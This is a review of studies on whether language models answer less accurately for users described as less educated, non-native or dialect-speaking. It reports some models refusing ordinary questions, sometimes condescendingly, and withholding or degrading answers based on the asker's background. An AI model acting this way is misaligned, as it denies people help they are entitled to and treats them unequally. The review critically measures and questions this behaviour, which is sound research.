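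The experiments also made their roles obvious, through a named character, a strong opinion or deliberate training. A misspelled question or a page of gossip is a much weaker cue about who is writing. There seems to be no published test of whether such weak cues change what a model represents as true. Researchers could test this by asking the same questions in careful and careless prose, keeping those the model gets wrong only in the careless version, and checking whether a probe still ranks the correct answer first.

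## Do users described as less educated or non-native get less accurate answers?

The main evidence that a user's background affects accuracy comes from tests of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, three models released in early 2024. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026) put a short first-person biography before each multiple-choice question. They used all 817 questions from TruthfulQA and 1,000 from SciQ, a set of science exam questions. The system prompt told the models to reply with one of the answer choices and didn't mention the biography.

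Poole-Dayan and colleagues sorted responses into correct, incorrect and refused. They calculated accuracy as the share of all questions a model answered correctly, so a refusal lowered the score as much as a wrong answer did.

### Jimmy, Alexei and the two doctors

The characters in the first experiment included Dr Sharon Williams, a Harvard-trained neuroscientist from Boston, and Dr Anika Patel, an astrophysicist from Mumbai whose English is "not so perfect, yes?" The less educated characters included Jimmy, a Texan who "didn't get much schoolin'", and Alexei, a man from a small Russian village who speaks broken English. Both men like fishing and fixing old cars. Poole-Dayan and colleagues adapted the Williams biography from an earlier study and had GPT-4 write the others, asking it for someone "very educated" or "very uneducated" and adding "and speaks poor English" for the non-native speakers.

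On TruthfulQA, all three models were significantly less accurate for the less educated characters and the non-native speakers than with no biography (p < 0.05). On SciQ, Claude was significantly less accurate for less educated characters, both native and non-native speakers (p < 0.01). Llama was significantly less accurate only for the less educated non-native speaker, at the looser threshold of p < 0.1, and GPT-4's small losses were not significant. Accuracy fell most for the character who was both less educated and a non-native speaker.

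When users were described as less educated, GPT-4 and Llama were significantly less accurate on the 437 TruthfulQA questions selected because they fooled GPT-3, but not on the other 380. We would expect this if the models were repeating popular myths to people who seemed likely to believe them. However, finding a significant loss on one set and a non-significant loss on the other does not show that the two losses differ.

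The significance tests also show only that a model would probably do worse on other questions after reading the same biography, not that it would do worse after reading about a different Texan who left school early. Each group includes very few people, so the results could depend heavily on which biographies were chosen.

### An educated stranger as the comparison

Jimmy's biography adds irrelevant text to a question, makes the message sound like small talk, and describes someone with little schooling. Comparing answers with and without it can't separate these three effects. An educated person's biography also adds irrelevant small talk, so comparing answers between the two biographies comes closer to isolating the effect of education.

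Poole-Dayan and colleagues made this comparison possible in a second experiment. They wrote one pair of biographies for an American and one for an Iranian, keeping the hobbies and other details the same within each pair and the language very similar. The percentages of correct answers were:

| Model and test | No biography | American, educated | American, less educated | Iranian, educated | Iranian, less educated |
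|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0 | 79.9 | 79.1 | 80.4 | 80.2 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, TruthfulQA | 44.1 | 48.5 | 45.7 | 48.4 | 50.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, SciQ | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | 78.2 | 76.5 | 74.1 | 77.4 | 66.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus, SciQ | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |

Llama's results on SciQ show why the baseline matters. Llama scored 14 points lower for the less educated American than with no biography, but it scored 21 points lower for the educated American. Its score was therefore 7 points higher for the less educated American than for the educated one, while it was 11 points lower for the less educated Iranian than for the educated Iranian. Both American biographies lowered Llama's accuracy, but the drops did not track education.

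GPT-4's scores differed by less than one point within each pair. Only Claude was consistently less accurate for the less educated person. Its accuracy was about 2.4 points lower on each test for the less educated American, and 11 points lower on TruthfulQA and 25 points lower on SciQ for the less educated Iranian. If the effects of education and nationality had been additive, Claude would have scored about 92% on SciQ for the less educated Iranian instead of 69%.

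The first experiment's result on TruthfulQA also did not recur in GPT-4 or Llama, two of the three models. Neither was significantly less accurate for these less educated characters than with no biography, and Llama was significantly more accurate for the Iranian character.

### Country and gender

For a third experiment, Poole-Dayan and colleagues adapted the web biographies of real PhD students. They gave each a man's and a woman's name from the United States, Iran or China. They couldn't find suitable biographies of less educated people, so they had GPT-4 generate these and edited them. Claude, which scored 78.2% on TruthfulQA and 95.6% on SciQ without a biography, now scored as follows:

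| User | TruthfulQA, educated | TruthfulQA, less educated | SciQ, educated | SciQ, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American man | 80.7 | 74.4 | 95.2 | 92.3 |
| American woman | 78.7 | 74.8 | 95.0 | 91.6 |
| Iranian man | 75.8 | 74.7 | 92.9 | 79.8 |
| Iranian woman | 72.3 | 72.5 | 91.3 | 80.1 |
| Chinese man | 82.2 | 74.9 | 95.7 | 84.8 |
| Chinese woman | 81.0 | 71.5 | 95.3 | 82.8 |

On TruthfulQA, Claude scored higher than its own control for the educated American man (p < 0.1) and for both educated Chinese users (p < 0.05). Describing the user as foreign was therefore not enough to lower its accuracy. It did worse for educated Iranians on both tests.

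Poole-Dayan and colleagues conclude that low education compounds the effect of country. This holds for Claude on SciQ, where its accuracy was about 3 points lower for users described as less educated Americans than for educated ones, and the same gap was about 12 points for Iranians and Chinese. It does not hold consistently on TruthfulQA, where the gap was 5 points for Americans, 8 for Chinese and less than 1 for Iranians.

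Claude was also less accurate for women. On TruthfulQA, the gap was 2.2 points among educated users and 1.8 among less educated ones. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also report a significant 0.8-point gap (p < 0.005) among less educated users on SciQ, but a simple comparison of the published percentages gives p ≈ 0.08, even if all four runs of each question are treated as independent.

GPT-4's scores did not differ significantly among the educated users. For the less educated users, it scored 2.3 points lower on SciQ on average, with similar drops for all three countries, and about the same on TruthfulQA. Llama scored 15 points lower on SciQ for the less educated users but 3 points higher on TruthfulQA.

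The 15-point drop may have little to do with education. Llama scored 89–91% on SciQ with the biographies of real students, but only 67% and 77% with the generated biographies of educated people in the second experiment, which is within the 66–77% range for less educated people. Poole-Dayan and colleagues report no systematic differences between real and synthetic biographies, but for Llama on SciQ the difference is at least 12 points. Having a model write the biographies can't fully explain the drop, since Llama lost little accuracy on SciQ with most of the generated characters in the first experiment.

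MIT News's article on the study reports significant drops in accuracy across all three models and both tests. None of the three experiments showed this on its own. The finding that held when the baseline and the biographies changed is that Claude 3 Opus was less accurate for less educated users, especially foreign ones.

### How much of the gap is refusals?

Claude refused 10.9% of the questions from less educated foreigners, compared with 3.8% from educated foreigners, 3.0% from less educated Americans, 3.3% from educated Americans and 3.6% when no biography was given. GPT-4 refused less than 0.2% in every group, and Llama less than 2%. These figures are averages over both tests and all the biographies in each group.

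Refusals and wrong answers combine in a simple way:

accuracy = (1 − share refused) × accuracy on the questions answered

The tables from the second and third experiments cover five educated foreigners and five less educated ones. Averaged over both tests, Claude's accuracy was 85.9% for the first group and 75.7% for the second, a gap of about 10 points. Claude also refused to answer more often for the second group, by 7.1 points. Those extra refusals could explain at most about 7 of the 10 points, even if Claude would have answered all of the refused questions correctly.

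Dividing each accuracy by the share of questions answered gives a more realistic estimate. On the questions it answered, Claude was right 89.2% of the time for the educated foreigners and 84.9% for the less educated ones. So refusals account for roughly 6 points of the gap and wrong answers for 4. The split is approximate because the refusal rates also include Alexei and Dr Patel, whose accuracy appears only in a chart.

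Refusals explain none of the gap for less educated Americans. Claude refused them slightly less often than educated Americans, yet its accuracy was about 3.5 points lower. GPT-4 almost never refused, so its loss of accuracy on SciQ must also come from wrong answers. Caution therefore can't explain all the results, though it seems to explain many of Claude's refusals. For example, Claude told Alexei that it wasn't comfortable discussing bombs and suggested talking about fishing or folk music. When the same question came without a biography, it correctly answered that the bombs were nuclear. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found similar refusals about anatomy, drugs, Judaism and the September 11 attacks when the user was described as a less educated Iranian or Russian.

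### What the 43.74% covers

Poole-Dayan and colleagues also report that, in the refusals they annotated, Claude used condescending, patronising or mocking language 43.74% of the time with less educated users and less than 1% of the time with educated users. MIT News also describes these figures as shares of refusals, not of all responses. If the rate was similar for less educated foreigners and Americans, less than 5% of Claude's responses to less educated foreigners were condescending refusals.

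Some of the published examples do not fit this description. In the appendix to the 2024 version, Poole-Dayan and colleagues quote Claude correctly telling Alexei, "Bar graph is right answer". Another quoted response correctly explains the water cycle in broken English. Either the researchers annotated some responses that were not refusals, or they counted some real answers as refusals, which would make the reported refusal rate too high and Claude's reported accuracy too low.

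In some examples, Claude also seems to have answered in the voice of the person in the biography instead of replying to that person. When a less educated foreigner asked about investing, Claude replied, "In my village, we do not worry about such complicated money matters." In another response, it wrote as a man who knew more about car repair and whittling, Jimmy's interests, than about biology. The published examples do not show how common this was. If it happened often, some of Claude's errors may have had the same cause as those of models told to answer as a layperson. That would also be evidence against the view that post-training has firmly settled who speaks.

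### Lack of education or lack of relevance

Dr Williams and Dr Patel are scientists, but Jimmy and Alexei have no obvious reason to ask the science questions in SciQ. The first experiment therefore varied both how educated the person was and how well they fitted the question. The third did so too, to a lesser extent, by comparing PhD students with people who had little schooling. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also acknowledge that their generated characters are caricatures, which may exaggerate the results.

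Accuracy can depend heavily on whether the description of the asker is relevant to the question. *Who's Asking?* (Akpinar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on about 4,100 factual questions from five collections. Each question followed a description of either someone likely to ask it or a person picked at random, such as an aspiring shipbroker. On questions about biomedical research, Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy was 40% with no description, 48% with a relevant one and 18% with a random one. For the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 53%, 55% and 44%. Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1 each lost 3 to 4 points on these questions with a random description.

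Akpinar and colleagues examined 2,000 cases in which a random description had changed whether the model was right. The model claimed not to know the answer in 868 cases, explicitly withheld information because of the asker's apparent intentions in 229, and refused because the question seemed irrelevant to the person in 206. In 35 cases, it answered as if it were the asker. A case could fall into more than one of these categories. When an orthodontist asked which river flows through a European gorge, one model replied that its own knowledge was in dentistry.

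Akpinar and colleagues also compared people with different reading levels and expertise, and every description was about the subject of the question. This comparison is the closest to a replication of the education result. Averaged over the five collections, Claude 3 Sonnet was 3.3 points less accurate for people with the lowest reading level than for those with the highest, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 1.7 points less accurate. Claude 3.5 Haiku showed no average difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's largest loss was 5.2 points, on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA.

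Some of the people with the lowest reading level were young children, so these differences may partly reflect age. Low expertise alone had even less effect. Each of the three Claude models had an average accuracy for low-expertise askers, such as a high school student preparing a science project, within about one point of its average for a senior specialist. On the biomedical questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more accurate for the student (57.6%) than with no description of the asker (53.2%).

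The gaps may be smaller partly because Akpinar and colleagues told the models to act as objective question-answering assistants. On a set of short factual questions, adding a random description changed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy by 22% in relative terms without this instruction and by 0.3% with it. Poole-Dayan and colleagues gave no such instruction, but the comparison suggests that much of the apparent effect of education in their first experiment could come from Jimmy and Alexei being unrelated to the questions.

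### Profiles that an assistant remembers

People rarely describe their background before asking a science question. An assistant is more likely to learn about it from earlier conversations and store it in memory. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Personalization Trap*, simulated such a memory by placing a user profile in the system prompt. They wrote an advantaged and a disadvantaged version of each of 30 people, varying their demographics, family background, social connections and resources.

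They then gave 15 models a test of emotional understanding. One question asks what Kevin most likely feels when he unexpectedly hears that he will be promoted, and the correct answer is joy rather than pride or relief. The researchers removed nine of the 42 questions because annotators thought the answer might reasonably depend on a person's background. For six of the models, the percentages of correct answers were:

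| Model | No profile | Advantaged user | Disadvantaged user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.9 | 80.1 | 77.4 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 84.9 | 64.9 | 62.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.9 | 81.6 | 76.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 78.6 | 76.0 | 70.8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 63.6 | 69.9 | 69.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6 | 58.7 | 65.6 |

Across all 15 models, adding an advantaged user's profile lowered accuracy by an average of 3.6 points. Changing the profile to a disadvantaged user's lowered it by only another 0.8 points. As with the biographies, comparing the disadvantaged profile with no profile would make the effect of disadvantage look much larger than it is.

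Individual models differed from the average, however. Six were significantly more accurate for advantaged users, and all six were large or highly capable for their time. DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Maverick were about 5 points less accurate for disadvantaged users than for advantaged ones, a larger drop than from adding a profile at all. Qwen2.5 7B was the only model that was significantly more accurate for disadvantaged users.

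These results do not isolate the effect of education. One pair contrasts a full professor at Stanford with an adjunct at a regional university, both of whom are highly educated. Only 33 questions remain, so a single answer changes the score without a profile by 3 points. Choosing between joy and relief is also a matter of judgment, so the user's circumstances may affect a model's answer more than they would on a chemistry question.

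Personalisation also changes answers to exam questions. In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) had 800 people ask ChatGPT or Gemini the same questions from their own accounts. On two medical questions from MMLU, the answers varied more between users than when the researchers repeatedly asked the underlying models without user history. The researchers had picked questions that the models already answered inconsistently. In a separate test with simulated users and 514 MMLU questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored consistently lower with a user's history or profile than without either. The researchers did not compare users by education or native language, so the study does not show which of these groups loses the most accuracy.

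Stating a user's identity explicitly may also exaggerate its effect. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of conveying a user's age, gender or race, including names, direct statements and earlier conversations, across seven models. The most explicit cues produced larger differences between groups than the subtler ones. If the same is true of education, studies that include a lack of schooling in the user's biography will overstate the effect on people who never mention it.

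### Tests on current models

No one seems to have published a repeat of the biography experiment on the strongest assistants of late 2026, and no developer seems to have published its models' factual accuracy by the user's education or native language. OpenAI researchers have tested how ChatGPT treats users with different names, but Akpinar and colleagues describe that work as a study of gender and racial stereotypes in open-ended tasks.

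*DRIFTLENS* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how stored user attributes affect Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three other models. It used 422 questions about dilemmas, such as a dispute at work, where the user's background should make no difference. Storing the user's education changed which considerations the models raised in their reasoning, though less than storing a disability did. The questions have no correct answers, so the study can't show whether the reasoning got worse.

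The most relevant recent test is Cahyono's *Remembered as Brief* (2026), which gave five assistants, including GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, 100 questions about everyday decisions and counted how many answers left out at least one critical point. For example, when a user with an attached garage asks where to put a generator to keep it out of the rain, a good answer has to warn about carbon monoxide.

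The main comparisons varied notes in the assistant's memory, but none about the user's education or native language. Some of these notes had large effects. When the memory recorded a preference for short, simple answers, the share of answers with a critical omission rose from 16% to 64% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, from 4% to 14% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and from 4% to 12% for GPT-6 Luna. A note that the user was anxious and "not good with numbers" raised that share by 7 to 12 percentage points in three of the five models, compared with irrelevant notes of similar length. A less educated user could therefore get worse answers if an assistant recorded that they struggle with numbers or want things kept simple, even if their schooling alone has no effect.

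Earlier trends conflict, so they don't reliably predict what a new biography experiment would find. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was much less affected by who was asking than Claude 3 Sonnet was, which suggests that the problem shrinks as models improve. But on the test of emotional understanding, the models that did worse for disadvantaged users were mostly the stronger ones.

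## Do dialect and non-native phrasing have the same effect as a stated identity?

Users who never mention their education or origin may still reveal them through their grammar and word choice. If an assistant then answers less accurately, it may have inferred something about the user and adjusted its answer, as Claude 3 Opus seems to have done with biographies of people who had little schooling. Or it may have misread the question because its training text contained little writing of that kind. Developers could address the first problem by training models to ignore who is asking, and the second by training them on more varieties of English.

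A stated identity leaves the question's wording unchanged, so it shouldn't make the question harder to understand. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) put one of 18 identities, such as "teenager" or "PhD", before TruthfulQA questions. The accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B varied by up to 3.8% between identities. Across the three open models it tested, factual accuracy varied more with the user's education than with age, gender, race, religion or employment.

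Probes on Llama's activations distinguished true answers from false ones with 86–87% accuracy regardless of the identity. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the identity changes which answer the model gives but not how it represents the facts. This is plausible, but the evidence is inconclusive. The 3.8% is the gap between the best and worst of 18 scores, so some of it may be chance. If the identity affects only a few percent of answers, the model's representation of those facts could also change without changing the probes' average accuracy much.

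### Exam questions rewritten in dialect

Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, used a program called Multi-VALUE to rewrite test questions in six varieties of English. The program applies grammatical rules that linguists have documented. For example, it can turn "She is always studying" into "She always be studying". The researchers rewrote the questions but not the answer options, and tested Gemma 2B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o mini on SciQ, MMLU and BoolQ, a set of questions that people had typed into Google. The changes in GPT-4o mini's accuracy, in percentage points, were:

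| Variety of English | BoolQ | SciQ | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicano | −0.5 | −0.1 | −6.1 |
| Appalachian | −2.0 | −0.5 | −2.8 |
| Southern | −1.9 | −0.5 | −1.7 |
| African American | −1.9 | −0.7 | −2.3 |
| Indian | −2.3 | −1.2 | −2.7 |
| Singaporean | −3.1 | −1.6 | −2.8 |

The smaller models lost more on BoolQ, where Mistral lost 5.6 points and Gemma 4.8 on questions in Singaporean English. On SciQ, no model lost more than 2.6 points in any dialect.

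The large loss for Chicano English on MMLU is probably misleading. Multi-VALUE altered only 6,772 MMLU questions for this dialect, and the table compares accuracy on those with accuracy on all 11,672 questions in standard English. The altered questions may have been harder. Among the questions that GPT-4o mini had answered correctly in standard English, Chicano English lowered accuracy the least of the six dialects.

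Pan and colleagues also report losses of up to 21.6%, but these are measured only on questions that the model got right in standard English. The largest loss was for Gemma 2B on MMLU in Singaporean English. Yet Gemma's overall accuracy was 34.1% in both standard and Singaporean English, so it must have gained about as many right answers as it lost. Its score is not far above the 25% expected from guessing, so many of its answers probably changed by chance, as they could with almost any rewording. The study did not include a control condition with the questions reworded in standard English, which would have shown how much of the loss was due to dialect.

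Three grammatical rules caused much of the drop in accuracy: using "it" where standard English uses "there", dropping "is" or "are" before a noun phrase, and replacing "you" with "y'all". On the questions where one of these rules applied, that rule alone accounted for at least 45% of the drop caused by the full dialect. In African American, Appalachian and Southern English, the share was 64–85%. These figures also come only from questions that the models had first answered correctly, so part of each drop may be random.

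The differences between rules are more informative. Dropping "the" rarely lowered accuracy, whereas moving a prepositional phrase to the start of the sentence lowered it in all three models. Both changes sound non-standard, so the effect seems to depend on how each one alters the sentence. The dialect versions were also harder for a separate language model to predict, and Singaporean English, the least predictable, generally lowered accuracy the most. This suggests that the models had trouble with the text itself. "Y'all" is harder to explain this way, because it barely obscures a question but reveals a good deal about where the asker comes from.

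Multi-VALUE may exaggerate the effect of dialect, because it uses uncommon rules more often than speakers do. It may also understate the effect. *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (2024) used reasoning questions that people had rewritten in African American English, and Pan and colleagues note that human-written dialect has caused larger losses than Multi-VALUE's output. There seems to be no published test of how dialect affects the strongest assistants of late 2026 on factual questions.

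### Less fluent requests for help with writing

Non-native writing differs from standard English in more than grammar. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, built a dataset called FABLE to separate five aspects of fluency: content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar, and mechanics such as spelling and punctuation. They started with requests that real users had typed in Chinese for help with writing tasks, such as summaries, personal messages and stories. A language model translated these into English at four levels of proficiency in each aspect, producing 190,911 versions. They then gave the same sample of 5,000 versions to 34 open models.

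Requests with weaker content, organisation or vocabulary tended to get responses that were weaker in the same ways, although the models did not reproduce the misspellings and grammatical mistakes. A one-level improvement in an aspect of a request's fluency was associated with a rise of 0.04 to 0.14 points in the response's overall quality, on a five-point scale. By comparison, a model ten times larger scored about 0.21 points higher.

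These scores, which another language model gave, measure how well a response met a writing request, not whether its facts were right, although Zhou and colleagues discuss them under the heading of correctness. A low score also need not reflect bias against the user. A request with poorly developed content gives the model less information to use, and a message drafted for someone who uses simple words perhaps should use simple words too.

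The translations may also have lost some of the original meaning. People who checked 100 of them gave them an average of 4.13 out of 5 for preserving it. The scoring model was given an accurate translation of the original request, so a response could lose marks for correctly following a garbled version. In a further test on pairs of requests with similar meanings, requests with better content, vocabulary and mechanics still tended to get better responses, but those with better grammar tended to get worse ones. If models gave people worse help because they sounded foreign, grammatical mistakes should have lowered the scores.

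### Naming a group and sounding like one

Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, compared stated identity with dialect directly. They gave Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 3 VL 8B the openings of 2,219 Wikipedia sentences about gender, race, religion and politics, and asked for a one-sentence response. Three versions of the prompt were in standard English and described the user as a Black, Singaporean or White man who worked as a sales executive. The other three did not describe the user, and gave the instruction in standard English, African American English or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. The African American English version began "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this".

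Gemma failed to complete the task more often when the user said he was Black than when he said he was White, while Qwen never refused. Across both models, responses to the Black user were slightly less similar to the Wikipedia text. Both gaps narrowed when the prompt used African American English instead of stating the user's race. Haq and Saldías conclude that users get better results by sounding like members of a group than by saying they belong to it.

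Leaving out the description may explain most of this improvement. The plain instruction in standard English didn't describe the user either, and it led to slightly fewer failures than the instruction in African American English and about the same similarity score. Only Singlish did better than the plain instruction. Most of Gemma's failures were replies such as a request for the full prompt, not refusals in the usual sense.

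The similarity score compares the meanings of two texts, as represented by a language model, and does not measure accuracy. A response with a false date could still match Wikipedia almost perfectly. The gap between the Black and White users was also only 0.008, on a scale where identical texts score 1. A response could match Wikipedia less closely without being wrong, because many Wikipedia sentences have several true endings. For an opening about anarchism in Algeria, the responses variously mentioned anti-authoritarian thought and the country's Berber and Arab communities.

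The experiment also says little about comprehension, because only the instruction was in dialect. The text that the models had to complete was always in standard English. The three designs therefore answer different questions:

| Study | What varied | What the researchers scored | What it can show about identity and wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | The grammar of the question | Correct answers to multiple-choice questions | Whether dialect lowers accuracy, but not whether the cause is the wording or a judgement about the asker |
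| Zhou and colleagues | The fluency of a writing request | A language model's ratings of the response | Which aspects of wording matter for quality, but not how a stated identity compares |
| Haq and Saldías | A stated identity or the dialect of the instruction | Failures to respond, similarity to Wikipedia and negative tone | Whether the two cues have different effects, but not whether either changes accuracy |

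A much larger study of advice confirms that dialect and stated identity have different effects. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B for medical, legal and salary advice. They signalled the user's race through a name, an explicit label, an earlier conversation or dialect, and measured how each cue changed the answer to each question. Names and labels changed the answers in similar ways, with an average correlation of 0.84, but the correlation between dialect and the other cues averaged only 0.49.

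Tonneau and colleagues also asked the models to guess the user's race. GPT-5.2 guessed correctly 99.3% of the time when a label identified the user as Black, but only 9.7% of the time when the prompt was in African American English. OLMo 2 never guessed that users writing in this dialect were Black, yet dialect changed its advice more than it changed the other two models' advice. Wording can apparently affect an answer even when the model does not identify the group. But a model's stated guess is weak evidence of what it represents internally, and the study measured differences in advice, not accuracy.

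### Changing the label but not the words

*Native Design Bias* (Reusens, Borchert and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to separating identity from wording while also measuring accuracy. The researchers collected over 12,000 prompts from 124 native and non-native English speakers. Each writer filled in part of a task, such as a multiple-choice question, so that it led to a given answer. On tasks with a definite answer, the five models tested were at most one percentage point more accurate for native speakers.

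The researchers then told the models to respond as if to a native or a non-native speaker. The label was sometimes right and sometimes deliberately wrong, so each group's own words appeared with both labels. The percentages of correct answers were:

| Model | Native writer, "native" | Native writer, "non-native" | Non-native writer, "native" | Non-native writer, "non-native" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
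| GPT-3.5 | 84 | 83 | 83 | 81 |
| GPT-4o | 94 | 94 | 93 | 93 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 87 | 85 | 86 | 84 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 88 | 63 | 87 | 63 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 83 | 83 | 83 | 82 |

When the label stayed the same, changing the writer, and therefore the wording, changed accuracy by no more than 2 points in any model. Changing the label made almost no difference to GPT-4o or Qwen, but it lowered Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy by about 25 points, whoever had written the prompt.

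Much of that loss may come from the form of the answers rather than a lack of knowledge. When told that the user was a non-native speaker, Sonnet answered several questions in Spanish, French or Indonesian. Haiku lost marks because it explained the options instead of picking one, and GPT-3.5 lost them because it repeated the instructions. The label was also part of an instruction about how to respond, which is a stronger cue than a user mentioning that English is their second language.

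Reusens and colleagues also had the models guess whether each writer was a native speaker before answering. GPT-4o generally recognised non-native writers by grammatical errors or awkward phrasing. When it guessed correctly, about 82% of its answers were right for both native and non-native writers, so recognising a writer as non-native did not make its answers less accurate.

Most of the non-native writers rated their own English as advanced, so the study may understate the effect of weaker English. However, all five models were more accurate with non-native writers' food reviews when judging how positive the reviews were. GPT-4o scored 84% on these and 77% on native speakers' reviews, because it more often rated the native speakers' reviews as more positive than the writer intended.

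### The same question after a different conversation

A cleaner test would put the clue about identity in an earlier message and vary the wording of the final question separately. Suppose that a user first asks about something unrelated, in either standard English or dialect, and then asks an exam question in one or the other. If A(first, second) is the accuracy on the exam question, then:

identity effect = A(standard, standard) − A(dialect, standard)

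wording effect = A(dialect, standard) − A(dialect, dialect)

The first line compares answers to identical exam questions, so misreading the questions cannot explain a difference. In the second line, the earlier messages already show how the user writes, so any further loss of accuracy is more likely to come from the question's wording. The two effects add up to the whole gap between someone who always writes in standard English and one who always writes in dialect. The earlier messages would have to make the same request in both versions, since a change of subject could also affect the answer.

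Kearney, Binns and Gal ran something close to the first comparison. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025), they added identically worded questions about medicine, law, politics, benefits and salaries to 8,011 real conversations between people and chatbots. Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B responded differently to users of different ethnicities and genders, on more than half of the questions in some subjects.

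The subjects of the conversations might explain these differences, and some users may have said who they were. Misreading the questions can't explain them. Kearney and colleagues selected the medical and legal questions on which each model was least certain. They checked whether answers were consistent between groups, not whether the answers were correct.

The differences between groups are small. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.6 27B, using these conversations and a second, larger collection. The models' answers differed between groups on at most about 2.5 of 50 questions. Recommended salaries differed by at most $571 between groups, but by up to $20,000 between individual conversations. The topic of a conversation predicted the advice better than the user's sociodemographic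 group did.

Education made less difference to the advice than almost any other trait, perhaps because the models can't detect it. Neplenbroek and colleagues asked Kimi K2.6, a larger open model, to infer users' traits from their conversations. It scored 33.0 out of 100 on education, while always naming the most common level would have scored 59.7. On English proficiency it scored 70.4, against 58.9 for always naming the most common answer. Probes can detect a user's education in conversations written to reveal it, but ordinary conversations seem to contain far weaker clues. Inferences about the user are therefore more likely to be a problem for non-native speakers than for native speakers with little schooling, unless the latter mention their schooling.

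No published study seems to have run the full test, which would use questions with known answers and matched earlier messages in standard English and dialect. Researchers could also ask the model, in a separate conversation, to restate each dialect question in standard English. If it restated a question correctly but answered it wrongly only in dialect, misreading would probably not explain the error.
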